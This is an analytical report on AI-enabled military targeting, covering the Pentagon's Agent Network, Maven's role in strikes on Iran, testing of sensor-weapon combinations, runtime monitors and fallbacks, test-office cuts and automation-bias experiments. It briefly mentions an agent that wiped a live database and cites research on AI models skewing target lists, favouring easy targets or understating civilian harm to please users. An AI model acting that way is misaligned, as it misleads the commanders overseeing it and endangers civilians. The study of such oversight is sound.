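In Stanley's demonstration, a user began by clicking on a detection, but Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced in June 2026, is meant to start working without a user's request. Its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds, according to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, a press release from the Department of War, the Pentagon's new name. The Pentagon's AI office leads the project with the commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The contractors are Palantir and Lumbra, which makes software for coordinating agents.

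According to the release, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", and commanders remain in charge of every decision. But the agents still determine which developments reach the commander. If they scan 500 reports and present options for 10, nobody may look at the other 490.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports several objections, including one from Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. He argued in 2025 that a language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each fragment of text it processes, so it will invent answers when a task needs more. This limit matters less if the agent passes the hard calculation to a conventional solver and only has to supply the right inputs.

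Supervision is a harder problem. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about agents, cited a company whose agent wiped a live database, and warned about confident agents that run without a log or a human responsible for them. An intelligence security official at the Pentagon, who does not work on Agent Network, said that many offices were building their own agents and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. The press release promises rigorous testing during development and fielding but includes no test results.

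### What the war against Iran showed

Officials have published counts of the targets US forces struck in Iran. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) gives 1,000 for the first 24 hours. In a court statement described in C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026), Stanley put the total at more than 2,000 after four days. CENTCOM, which ran the campaign, lists about 6,000 after 13 days in its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). At the conference Harper covered, Stanley said Maven had helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

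| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First 4 days | 2,000 | 500 |
| First 13 days | 6,000 | about 460 |
| First 38 days | 13,000 | about 340 |

The first day was the busiest, as one would expect if staff had prepared many of the targets before the war. That day's total therefore reflects preparation and the number of weapons within reach, as well as the software's speed.

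CSIS describes the first day's total as ten times what was possible before Maven. But Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the campaign nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, 14 years before Project Maven began. Cooper may not have been counting targets, but the gap between the two comparisons is a good reason not to credit the software with a tenfold increase.

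Finding targets does not seem to have limited the campaign. The journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Project Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. The larger figure is about 15 times the average number that US forces struck each day. The supply of weapons was a more likely constraint. Stanley said that the war had shown a need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. At 340 targets a day and one munition for each, 90 days would use about 31,000 munitions.

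The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Stanley also said Maven identified the friendly unit best placed to strike each target and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and munitions. This is the clearest official statement that the software performed both pairing and planning in combat. Stanley, the official responsible for Maven, was speaking at a Palantir conference and gave no figure for how often staff accepted the proposals.

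It is also unclear which AI did what. CSIS wrote that Anthropic's Claude had powered all of Maven's language-model functions up to that point. Stanley's court statement instead credited Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, with helping US forces strike the first 2,000 targets, but did not explain how. The government filed the statement to support its bid to dismiss a lawsuit over a power plant for xAI's data centres, so it had a reason to stress Grok's importance. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that viewers of Stanley's demonstration might wrongly conclude that AI was running the war.

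The most serious independent evidence concerns a mistaken strike reported in Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), in which a Tomahawk missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had been part of the neighboring Iranian base until a fence separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed the change.

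Defense One concludes that Maven let staff select targets faster than they could check them. This is an inference, because the article gives no evidence that Maven nominated the school or that its speed caused anyone to skip a check. The record had been wrong for about ten years, so slower methods had also failed to correct it. But a faster process can act on more old records before anyone rechecks them. If one target record in 1,000 contained such an error, about 13 of 13,000 strikes would rely on a faulty record. Manson told GZERO Media that the ability to cross-check was quietly eroding, although commanders still made the final decision.

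### Air planning still runs on slides and spreadsheets

Planning a day of air operations is much harder than planning a single strike. Staff have to match targets to weapons, weapons to aircraft, and aircraft to crews, escorts, jammers and tankers. The result is an air tasking order, which lists every mission for a 24-hour period. The standard process takes 72 hours, a timetable that dates from the Vietnam War.

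In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) examined the Air Force's tools for this process. Some used AI, but none appeared to manage the whole cycle. Staff have recently built the list of targets mostly in Excel and PowerPoint, and headquarters struggle to keep their copies the same. A few aircraft wait on call for targets that appear suddenly, but they can't cover several dozen targets that a commander decides to move up from next week's list to tomorrow.

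Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software like Maven could greatly shorten the cycle. They liken the allocation of aircraft to the way delivery companies schedule parcels. The comparison fits tankers and crews fairly well, but a delivery company doesn't have to allow for an air-defence battery that moves after the plan is finished.

In their view, the main obstacle is getting access to the data, which is harder than writing the software. Individual units keep much of what a planner needs in their own slides and spreadsheets. A solver can't assign an aircraft whose availability is recorded only on a squadron's slide, so planning in service still depends on connecting these files to the software.

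### Ukraine, Britain and China

Ukraine's GIS Arta does a narrower job than Maven. It collects target positions from drones and observers and helps staff choose which guns, mortars or launchers should fire. The weapons attacking a target can be far apart, so an enemy who finds one does not find them all. Ukraine's larger system, Delta, is closer to Maven. It combines reports from many sources on a shared map, which commanders use to follow the battle and coordinate units. Both systems have been used for years against an enemy that jams radios and attacks command posts, which is a harder test than most American exercises.

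Britain's "digital targeting web" is still a plan. In its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, the government promised £1 billion for it and set 2027 as the delivery date. In the review's example, a sensor on a ship or in space identifies a target, and an F-35, a drone or a cyber attack disables it. This is a kill web in the full sense because the choice of weapon stays open until the target appears.

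Public documents reveal more about the Chinese military's goals than about the software it uses. The Pentagon's 2022 report on Chinese military power describes a concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which networks and AI would find weak points in an opponent's forces and direct strikes against them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco refer to Chinese "experimentation" with decision-support software for strategy and tactics. Neither source establishes that Chinese units routinely use pairing software, although secrecy could hide such use.

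### One platform between sensors and weapons

Maven gives commanders some of the freedom that a kill web is meant to provide. It drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and engineers can add sensors that the original design did not include. The US Space Force, for example, joined a Scarlet Dragon exercise in February 2023. Once a source is connected, any user with permission can combine its data with data from other sources. Staff can then choose the weapon when the target appears, as DARPA's planners wanted.

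This freedom depends on everything passing through Maven, so someone has to connect each new sensor to it first. The Army's version also exchanges data with AFATDS, the system that Army and Marine artillery units already use to direct their guns. After a person approves a strike, Maven sends the target and the fire order to AFATDS. The sensor and the gun never exchange data directly. This works for shelling a parked launcher, but a missile that needs updated target positions in flight requires a faster, more direct link.

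A central platform also needs computing power and connections that can survive an attack. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, called secure computing one of the department's biggest challenges and said the department wanted portable data centres near the front. Until units have those, a battery that loses its link to Maven also loses the shared picture and the ranked list of options.

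Replacing a component can be difficult even inside the platform. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which required contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon products. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said he could not easily turn on other models because fitting one into classified systems takes a lot of work, although Palantir says its software works with many models. By June, however, Grok was running in Maven, according to Stanley's court statement.

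Replacing Palantir itself would be much harder. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that making Maven the central platform for CJADC2 would lock the Pentagon in "for a decade". Terrill describes Maven as government-owned, but Stanley has called it Palantir's software-as-a-service product. Under that model, the customer normally pays for access and the supplier keeps the code. If Stanley is right, the Pentagon can choose freely among the sensors and weapons connected to Maven but has much less freedom to change the software itself.

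## Testing and certifying combinations assembled at runtime

A platform like Maven lets staff choose a sensor and a weapon when the target appears, so the two may never have worked together. The Pentagon's testing developed around weapons that stay the same. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), testers traditionally start once the requirements and design are largely settled. They use developmental tests to look for faults in the design, then operational tests to check whether the weapon works in realistic conditions. A pass applies only to the configuration tested.

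Every part of a kill web can pass its own tests and the combination can still fail. A radar that reports a target's position every four seconds is good enough for a map, but a target flying at 250 metres a second moves a kilometre between reports, and a missile's designers may have assumed one report a second. A busy command node can add several more seconds of delay without any visible sign that the track is stale. Two systems may also measure height from different surfaces, one from sea level and the other from the smooth mathematical surface that GPS uses, and in some places these differ by up to 100 metres.

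Some faults arise only when systems interact. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) point out in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* that when one unstable system feeds another, the second can amplify the first one's fluctuations. They give the example of a hypothetical air traffic control tool whose recommended landing order keeps changing until the controller ignores it.

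Security approvals have the same gap. An official authorises a system to operate after assessing the risks of its current configuration, but joining two authorised systems creates a route between them that neither assessment covered. The National Academies' *Digital Transformation in the Department of the Air Force* (2025) calls such routes "internal attack surfaces", because an intruder in one system can use them to reach others.

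### Why nobody can test every chain

Suppose a force has ten sensors, five command nodes and ten weapons, which form 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 chains. The commander wants 95 per cent confidence that each chain delivers wrong or late data less than once in 1,000 uses. This requirement does not cover whether the missile then hits. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of n trials without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ. This drops to 5 per cent at about 3,000 trials, so testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure for each chain. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 in total.

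Testing each of the 500 chains separately, at 3,000 trials per chain, would take 1.5 million trials, or about 205 years at 20 trials a day. New software in one sensor affects 50 chains and would require 150,000 new trials, while new software in a command node affects 100 chains and would require 300,000.

Testers could instead spread 3,000 trials at random over the whole web. If none failed, they could be confident that the average failure rate was below 1 in 1,000, provided that commanders used the chains in the same proportions as the tests did. But each chain would get only about six trials on average. If one chain failed one time in ten, the testers would miss it about 55 per cent of the time. An enemy who discovered the weak chain could then jam the alternatives and push the commander towards it.

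### Contracts checked before assembly

An assume-guarantee contract states what a component needs from its surroundings and what it guarantees if those needs are met. For example, a radar's contract guarantees that its tracks are at most one second old when it sends them, and a command node's contract guarantees that it passes them on within two seconds. A missile battery's contract assumes that the tracks it receives are at most four seconds old. Tracks sent through this chain arrive at most three seconds old, so the chain is acceptable. If a different node took five seconds, the tracks could be six seconds old on arrival, and software can reject that chain before anyone uses it.

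AGREE (Assume Guarantee Reasoning Environment) automates this for models written in AADL, a language for describing the architecture of aircraft electronics and similar systems. Engineers attach a contract to each part and another to the whole. A solver then searches for a case in which every part satisfies its contract but the whole violates its own, and displays any it finds. If the solver proves that no such case exists, the result covers every input the model allows, which no number of trials can do.

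Contracts also reduce testing, because testers can check 25 systems instead of 500 chains, but each system needs more trials than a chain would. A chain fails if any of its three parts fails, so each part must fail less than once in 3,000 uses to keep the chain's failure rate below 1 in 1,000. That takes about 9,000 trials per system, or 225,000 in total, about a seventh of the number needed to test every chain.

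The proof assumes that the contracts cover every way the parts affect each other. The National Academies committee notes that some properties combine more readily than others. Memory safety, which roughly means that programs sharing a computer can't interfere with each other, combines fairly well, but real-time deadlines are harder. Suppose the command node needs 0.4 seconds for each track. It meets its two-second deadline if five tracks arrive together, but if twelve do, the last one takes 4.8 seconds. The node's contract therefore has to include a maximum load, and someone has to keep count of the chains already using the node.

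The Army tried model checking of this kind while developing a scout helicopter, the Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft, which it cancelled in February 2024. An outside team had to modify each competitor's electronics without the manufacturer's direct help, while engineers at Galois, a software company, checked models of the planned changes. *Model Based Engineering Support for Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft* (Smith, Payne and colleagues, 2024) reports that the models predicted network configuration faults that later appeared in the laboratory. The team did not measure how many of its predictions were right or how many faults it missed. In the first demonstration, the schedule left too little time to act on the warnings.

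The most useful finding is that ambiguity in the design documents predicted trouble better than incompatibility did. Some documents, for instance, used several names for the same piece of hardware. A solver can compare two clear contracts in moments, but clarifying an ambiguous one means finding the engineers who wrote it. If a chain will be assembled during a fight, those engineers need to have clarified its contracts long before.

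Even a perfect proof only verifies that the system matches its specification. Validation means checking whether the specification suits the mission. If the battery's designers wrote "four seconds" with aircraft in mind, the solver will approve a chain that is too slow for a hypersonic missile.

### Monitors and trusted fallbacks

A runtime monitor, like those in STITCHES, can reject a track more than four seconds old without anyone having to prove that the software that produced it is correct. This works only if the monitor checks the right property, the clocks agree, and there is still time to react. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, a monitor that makes ten checks a second will block a good message about every 17 minutes.

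When a system has to keep operating and can't just reject bad data, engineers can add a simple, thoroughly tested fallback that takes over if the monitor detects that a complex controller is approaching an unsafe state. The F-16 has had a version of this since 2014, and it has saved several pilots. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot doesn't react, software rolls the wings level, pulls up and hands back control.

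Engineers then have to prove that the switch happens early enough and that the fallback works from every state in which it may have to take over. If both are true, the protected rule holds whatever errors the complex controller contains, even if it is an AI model that nobody fully understands. For example, if a drone flying at 50 metres a second must not cross a boundary, and the fallback needs 8 seconds to turn it around, the monitor has to switch at least 400 metres from the boundary. If the drone's position is two seconds old, the monitor needs 500 metres, so stale data can make this method fail too.

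Designs like this let testers concentrate on a small trusted core. The National Academies committee gives this as one reason a secure quadcopter developed for DARPA withstood repeated attacks by teams of friendly hackers. The result is good evidence that a small, verified core can resist intrusion, but it doesn't show that the approach works for a combination of systems with different owners.

A kill web also lacks an obvious safe state. A drone can circle, and a battery unsure of its target can usually hold fire, but a ship with a missile 20 seconds away is in danger if it holds fire and may hit a friendly aircraft if it fires. The most practical fallback is the ship's own radar and interceptors, a fixed chain that the Navy can test in the ordinary way. This is another reason to keep some platforms that can complete a kill chain alone.

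### Simulation, selected live tests and shorter lists

If each simulated trial takes one second, a single computer can run all 1.5 million in about 17 days. The result is only as good as the simulator, which testers have to check against live events. If about 300 live trials all agreed with the simulator, testers could say with 95 per cent confidence that the two disagree less than once in 100 trials. That limit is still ten times the failure rate the commander wanted to rule out, so any claim to have ruled out that rate depends on the simulator.

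Building a simulator that people can trust is slow. In *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt, Guertin and Robert describe how the developers of the F-35's Joint Simulation Environment underestimated the work, abandoned the first design and started again. The second version became a model for the field and let the F-35 enter full-rate production. But it came into use only after the manufacturer had built more than 1,000 aircraft, so the faults it helped reveal were more expensive to fix. The F-35 is one type of aircraft, whereas a kill web would need trustworthy models of many systems and the links between them.

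GAO reports that the Army's test command has run an event combining real and virtual equipment spread across the country, and that the command uses simulations to vary conditions such as the weather.

Live tests reveal more when the chains are chosen carefully. In the example, 100 chains are enough to test every sensor with every node and weapon, and every node with every weapon. These tests would reveal any fault that always appears when two particular systems are used together, but could miss rare faults and those that require a particular set of three.

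The last option is to approve only a short list of chains in advance. Testing 20 chains to the original standard takes 60,000 trials. If the chains are spread evenly over the five command nodes, losing one node leaves 16 approved chains, compared with 400 in the full web. The force therefore gives up much of the flexibility it built the web to gain.

| Approach | Failure-free trials needed | What it depends on |
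|---|---|---|
| Test every chain alone | 1,500,000 | Nothing changes during testing |
| Test each system against its contract | 225,000 | The contracts cover every interaction |
| Test 20 approved chains | 60,000 | Commanders stay on the list |
| Test the web at random | 3,000 | The average matters more than the worst chain |

A sensible force would combine these methods according to the stakes and use only approved chains to guide missiles near friendly aircraft.

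### What US rules require, and who signs

The main rule for operational tests is the Department of Defense instruction *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, which took effect in December 2024. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, showed no replacement as of April 2026. Testers must evaluate a system that represents what units will receive, with trained operators, realistic threats and the supporting systems it would work with. The scenarios can come from kill webs, and the tests should progress from components to systems of systems. When hardware or software changes, testers must review whether the change has affected their earlier data.

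These are good requirements, but each test still centres on one system that someone is buying, with the web as part of its surroundings. A radar can pass a test with two types of launcher and later guide a third type that wasn't in the test.

Software changes faster than this process was designed for. GAO found that the rules for the Pentagon's software pathway provide for repeated testing as a product develops, but the rules for the two pathways that account for most weapons spending largely don't. The Pentagon fully accepted 7 of GAO's 13 recommendations. GAO records that in March 2026 the Pentagon planned to revise its test policies by the end of the year. According to a letter that the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published in August, the Pentagon had not yet addressed any of the 13.

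The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.101* (2024), which is based partly on the directive on autonomous weapons, sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The Department of Defense (2025) added a guidebook on testing autonomous systems during development, though GAO notes that test guidance, unlike policy, is generally optional. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reported in March that the department had then issued a manual on cyber testing during development. However, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that many AI components have become difficult to test comprehensively and that the tools for assessing them are still emerging.

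Each system needs approval from several officials. The military services run the tests through programme managers and test agencies, and the director of the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) approves the operational test plans for major programmes. Security officials authorise the system to operate, and the Joint Interoperability Test Command certifies that it can exchange data with others. Aircraft also need a safety certificate, but it doesn't cover the data an aircraft sends to someone else's missile.

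When a commander connects a radar, a command post and a launcher for ten minutes, the three may have different owners and no shared programme manager. Unless someone has approved the combination beforehand, the commander in effect takes responsibility for it, probably without knowing its failure rate. A joint office could keep a list of tested combinations and their limits, and one named official could approve each entry.

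### The cuts to the operational test office

DOT&E is the natural candidate to examine chains that cross service boundaries because it is independent of the services. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals that included the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and the failed tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. In a memorandum of 27 May 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. According to *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, his reason was that "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" were slowing the delivery of weapons. The memorandum put the savings at more than $300 million a year.

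GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives figures for each part of the office, which add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Warren's letter, which also cites GAO, puts the starting figure at 126. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173. By GAO's breakdown, the office oversaw about three programmes per civilian post before the cuts, almost six just after them and about four by January.

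The ratio understates the damage, because the remaining staff had also taken on programmes outside their expertise, they told GAO. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports gaps in electronic warfare, the field of the wing that took over STITCHES. The office also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. As of February 2026, it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier" pathway, which the services use to field equipment quickly. Staff feared the services might use it to avoid operational tests.

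So far the harm from the cuts is a risk. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, describes no confirmed case of a faulty system reaching troops because of them. But a smaller office is less likely to find such a case, and the combinations in a kill web need more testing than single weapons. For example, Golden Dome, the planned missile shield for the United States, depends on many sensors and interceptors working together. Albon (2025) reports in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* that, according to sources, the office's plan to oversee Golden Dome's testing was part of the reason for the cuts.

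The public can also see less of the office's work. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office took its annual reports off its website in summer 2026. The reports, all unclassified, were among the few public sources on whether ABMS software was mature. The Pentagon called the removal a security measure, according to POGO, a watchdog group that has republished the reports.

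### Does slow testing cost lives?

Major US weapon programmes expect to take almost 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, according to GAO. In a war, soldiers and sailors may die while a useful improvement waits for approval. The Navy updated the combat software of its Aegis warships at sea in 2024, during the Houthi missile attacks in the Red Sea. A crew facing such attacks has good reason to want a probable improvement immediately rather than wait a year for it to be proven.

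Suppose a fleet will face 100 missile attacks during the six months it would take to test a new combination of sensors and interceptors. The fleet's existing defences would let 10 missiles through. The new combination would let 5 through if it is sound, but 30 if it has a hidden fault. If p is the probability of such a fault, using the combination at once would let through an average of 5 + 25p missiles, which is better than waiting whenever p is below 20 per cent.

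Schmidt, Guertin and Robert reply that testing can make fielding faster, because problems found early are cheaper to fix and troops hesitate to use equipment they don't trust. Schmidt and Guertin have directed the test office, so they have an interest in its survival. They support the point about trust more with reasoning than with measurements. The F-35's late simulator is better evidence for the point about cost. GAO, which compares testing to a "canary in the coal mine", adds that programmes often blame testing for delays that began with unrealistic plans.

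Both sides have a point, and which course is better depends on how quickly the fleet would notice a fault. Suppose a monitor exposes the fault after 20 attacks and the fleet returns to its old defences. A faulty combination would then let through 6 missiles before the switch and 8 after it, for a total of 14, compared with 30 if the fleet never switched. Using the combination at once would be better than waiting as long as p, the probability of a fault, was below about 55 per cent. Monitors and fallbacks therefore strengthen the case for fielding quickly, but both have to be tested first.

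## What the algorithms decide and what commanders decide

Nobody can test every combination in a kill web, so much depends on the person who approves a plan or a strike. Officials describe these systems in similar terms, saying that the software proposes and a person decides. The table applies that description to the five functions, with a dash where a system plays no part in the function.

| System | Connect | Pair | Plan | Choose | Authorise |
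|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STITCHES | Software converts messages alone, by rules people wrote | – | – | – | – |
| ACK | Software passes chosen tasks to other systems | Software proposes | Software proposes, without routes | Person | Person, though it is unclear who approves for an asset's owner |
| DASH and MASH tools | In MASH, the orchestrator passes data between tools alone | Software proposes a ranked list | Software proposes | Person | Person, sometimes in another command |
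| Maven | Software merges data alone, once engineers have connected the source | Software proposes a ranked list | Software drafts single strikes | Person | Person |
| Agent Network | Agents scan connected systems without being asked | Software proposes options | Software proposes options | Person, from what the agents present | Person |

Software works alone mainly in connecting systems, where engineers can check its output against a correct answer. People still handle the last two columns, mostly because policy, rather than the technology, requires it. A program that ranks options and sends the one a person chooses to a weapon's crew could, with a small code change, send its own top choice instead. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives a similar example involving a drone. Anduril's Altius can reportedly carry out a whole mission by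 itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision to attack.

### Decisions made before the list appears

The table also understates what people have delegated, because a ranked list depends on judgements that the user may never see. Consider two ways to strike a rocket launcher. Plan A has a 0.9 chance of success and would kill an expected two civilians. Plan B has a 0.7 chance and would probably kill none. The software scores each plan as

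100 × chance of success − w × expected civilian deaths,

where w is a weight that someone entered earlier. If w is 5, A scores 80 and B scores 70. If w is 15, A scores 60 and B still scores 70. The order changes at w = 10, so whoever chose the weight has largely decided which plan the commander sees first. A commander who sees only "80" and "70" can't tell that the ranking depends on how the software values a civilian's life.

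Constraints can hide a decision from commanders. A rule that keeps one tanker in reserve removes every plan that needs that tanker, including one that might save a ship. The rule may be wise, but a commander can waive it only if the screen shows that it ruled out plans.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that such software shapes a decision before a person becomes involved. They also describe ways in which advanced AI models could distort the list of targets. A model might learn to prefer targets that are easy to confirm over more important ones, or understate likely civilian harm because its users want to attack. Researchers have observed these kinds of failure in experiments, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways report no case in a fielded military system.

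### Human command and machine control

The most developed proposal for dividing the work comes from Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020), in *Mosaic Warfare*, a study that DARPA sponsored at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank. Patt had helped to launch mosaic warfare at DARPA. The study calls its approach "human command and machine control", and it works as follows:

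1. The commander writes task orders, which give the place, timing, priority and acceptable risk of each task, and enters an estimate of the enemy's strength.
2. The software finds out which units can communicate, and the commander decides which of them it may use.
3. Units bid for tasks, much as in ACK's marketplace, and the software combines the bids into one or more courses of action.
4. The commander picks one, or changes the task orders and runs the software again.

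Human staff would send the resulting orders at first, and the software could take over as commanders came to trust it. Commanders would still set the goals. Clark and colleagues consider a system that sets its own tasks and approves its own plans to be a different kind of AI from the one they propose.

The design delegates tactics to software, along with part of the decision about which officer commands which units. When jamming splits a force, the software divides it into groups that can still communicate and puts each under a commander. In armed forces, people normally make these assignments before a battle.

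Clark and colleagues tried the idea in three wargames set around 2035. One involved an evacuation from the Democratic Republic of Congo, another a regional power attacking American allies, and the third a network of enemy sensors and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya. A traditional team and a mosaic team had forces of roughly equal capability. The mosaic team had a command cell and three planning cells, which used a simplified version of the control software.

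The software gave the players three courses of action at a time. They could reject all three but couldn't write their own plan, because Clark and colleagues wanted to stop them from falling back on familiar tactics. This left the players to choose from the software's answers or reword the question.

Players accepted most of the plans quickly, which Clark and colleagues take as support for their hypothesis that commanders can come to trust such software. But they also report that players tended to accept its force packages "without significant question or analysis". Players relied on a single score for each plan, even though the score did not truly measure the force's capability. When some asked how an unusual force package would fight, the software could not explain. The games therefore show that people will readily use machine-made plans, but not that they can tell which plans are good.

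The mosaic team planned faster, and in the third game it was the only team to achieve its objectives. It lost more units than the traditional team, but they were worth less than a third as much. These results are weak evidence about a real war because the enemy followed a script, the mosaic team had more people, and the organisers assumed that engineers had already solved the problems of supply, communications, AI control and autonomy. In the third game, the traditional team also narrowed the gap in the number of simultaneous actions, largely by leaving tactics to its human subordinates. Some of the benefit may therefore come from delegation itself, whether to software or to people.

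### A hundred hours of checking

In the second DASH experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour. Checking each option for one minute would take more than 100 hours, so keeping up with one tool would require more than 100 reviewers working without a break.

No sensible staff would try to review every option. If the software shows only its best three for each of 20 problems, one reviewer can spend a minute on each of the 60. That means the software has rejected the other 99 per cent without anyone looking at them. The reviewer can still stop a bad plan, but the software has already made most of the choice by ranking the options.

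A minute is also too short for some checks. It may be enough to see that a bomb is too large for a target in a village. But someone has to find and compare newer pictures to discover that a building on an old target list has become a school, as in Minab.

### The Patriot shootings

Two accidents in the 2003 invasion of Iraq show how little a human decision may add when time is short. In the first, on 23 March, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile apparently heading for the battery. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their main communications equipment had not arrived, so they could not see the wider air picture, and the Tornado's identification signal was not working. Their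 training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later criticised the largely automatic way of operating, under which crews had learned to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles and many friendly aircraft were flying.

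Even very accurate software is dangerous when friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would have shown about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of the "missiles" on the screen would have been friendly aircraft.

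People can also mistakenly reject software output that is correct. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but that the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. A rule that people should overrule the software whenever they doubt it would not have saved that aircraft.

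### What experiments have measured

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues looked for automation bias (excessive trust in a machine's advice) and algorithm aversion (unjustified rejection of it) among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet judged whether the aircraft in ten pictures were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each picture. In most rounds, the cadet then received advice that the experimenters attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

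The experimenters compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or younger and with some university education. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

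The difference is encouraging, though its cause is uncertain. The cadets had military training, but they also knew more about AI and took the test three years after the public did. They changed their answers almost twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested. That would be sensible in real life, but in the experiment the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A reassuring label can therefore influence even fairly careful users.

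Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, which would make aversion much more common than bias. These figures are probably too high. The paper describes counting only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but its count of 516 for the cadets is nearly all the trials in which they would have received AI advice. With five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, 236 cadets would produce about 524 such trials. The 44.4 per cent therefore seems to include many trials in which cadets were right from the start and had no reason to change their answer.

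An Israeli experiment offers better evidence of aversion to AI. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an experiment in which Shereshevsky and two colleagues asked participants whether to approve strikes. Participants were more willing to approve them when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of what appears to be the same study, which tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a replica of a real targeting system.

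Neither experiment found that military users simply defer to the machine. But participants knew they were in a study, and neither experiment had them work for weeks with a tool that was nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better planning tools could therefore make their users less watchful.

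Better tools can still be worth using even if reviewers check their output less carefully. If a tool produces 100 plans, 30 of them bad, and a careful reviewer catches 27 of the bad ones, three get through. The same number get through if a better tool produces only three bad plans and the reviewer approves everything without checking, though the review then no longer catches any mistakes.

The West Point study also couldn't test errors of omission, in which people miss something because the software gave no alert. These errors may be the greater risk with Agent Network, because its agents determine which developments reach a commander.

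### Making approval count for more

A filter helps if people can check what it discards. After a battle or an exercise, reviewers could draw 60 of the 5,940 rejected options at random. If 5 per cent of the rejected options were better than those on the screen, the reviewers would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. This would come too late to change the original decision, but it would reveal a bad ranking rule before the next one.

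An explanation should show what could change the answer. In the rocket launcher example, the screen could display that A comes first only if w is below 10. The Israeli result suggests that more information can overcome unjustified distrust, but it does not establish that people then approve the right strikes. Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

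Commanders can also save their attention for decisions they can't take back. A commander who faces 20 problems in an hour has three minutes for each. If 14 only involve turning a camera or moving a refuelling time, the commander could let the software handle those within set limits and spend ten minutes on each of the other six, which are strikes. The limits would need an expiry time, because turning a camera away may be harmless at noon but disastrous an hour later, when a convoy depends on that camera.

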